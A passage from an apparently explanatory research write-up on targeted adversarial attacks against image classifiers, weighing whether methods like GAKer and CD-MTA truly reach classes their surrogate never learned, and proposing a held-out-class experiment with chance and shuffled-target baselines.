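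This succeeded 56.5% of the time. Success averaged 32.5% over the eleven most promising pairs of classes, and 21.1% over ten pairs in a harder split with fewer related classes. Inkawhich and colleagues also used ImageNet surrogates to attack scene classifiers. Over twelve selected scene classes with no ImageNet equivalent, success averaged 26.4%, where chance is 0.3%. These rates aren't comparable with CD-MTA's, because the researchers picked promising targets, optimised each image separately and needed some queries to the victim model. They show that a related class can stand in for a missing one, so removing a class's label from the surrogate doesn't remove all its information about that class.

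### An experiment that would settle the dispute

A decisive test would remove the held-out classes from the surrogate, the encoder and the generator, and measure what each removal costs. ImageNet is large enough for this. The experimenter would pick 200 classes for training the generator and hold out another 200, then train two surrogates of the same design:

| Surrogate | Generator's 200 classes | Held-out 200 | Other classes | Total |
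|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Included | Included | 400 | 800 |
| Uninformed | Included | Excluded | 600 | 800 |

Both surrogates would be trained on about the same number of photographs, so a difference between them would not be due simply to the amount of training. GAKer and CD-MTA would each train once against each surrogate, then target the held-out classes in attacks on victim models trained on all 1,000 classes.

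The held-out classes should include whole families, such as every kind of cat. If "tabby cat" is held out but "tiger cat" remains, the surrogate still learns most of what a tabby looks like. A second run could hold out scattered classes instead, to show how much training on related classes helps.

GAKer needs no further change, because its encoder is the surrogate. CD-MTA's encoder trains with the generator, so it isn't trained on the held-out classes either. CGNC would need a new CLIP trained without those classes. *PEEB* (2024), a study of bird classifiers, shows that such exclusions are possible, since it removed all 200 CUB classes from the pretraining data for its strict test. For CLIP, the experimenter would have to search both captions and pictures, because Udandarao and colleagues found that a concept often appears in one but not the other. This would be manageable for a public collection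 of a few million pictures. A second CLIP trained on an equally large but unfiltered sample would show how much of any drop in performance comes from the smaller collection.

Every method should use the same target pictures. The experimenter could draw ten pictures per held-out class at random from the validation set and publish the list before running any attack. The experimenter should not use a classifier to rank them. Attacking ten photographs toward each target picture would give 20,000 attacks. These would cover only 200 classes, and success varies widely between classes, so the error margins should come from resampling whole classes.

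Every score should appear beside three baselines:

- Chance. An attack that ignores the target can succeed at most 0.5% of the time when averaged over 200 held-out targets.
- The rate at which the victim assigns unaltered photographs to the target, using only photographs whose true class is different.
- The success rate after shuffling the target pictures, so that the generator receives a teapot, for example, while the test counts "viaduct" as success. This measures how much of the score comes from general disruption.

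If Gonçalves and colleagues are right, GAKer should lose most of its success when the uninformed surrogate replaces the informed one, while CD-MTA should lose little. If both lost a similar amount, that would mean CD-MTA also relies on what its surrogate learned about the supposedly unseen classes. If neither lost much, the existing scores on the 800 classes would fairly indicate how well these attacks handle classes the surrogate never learned.
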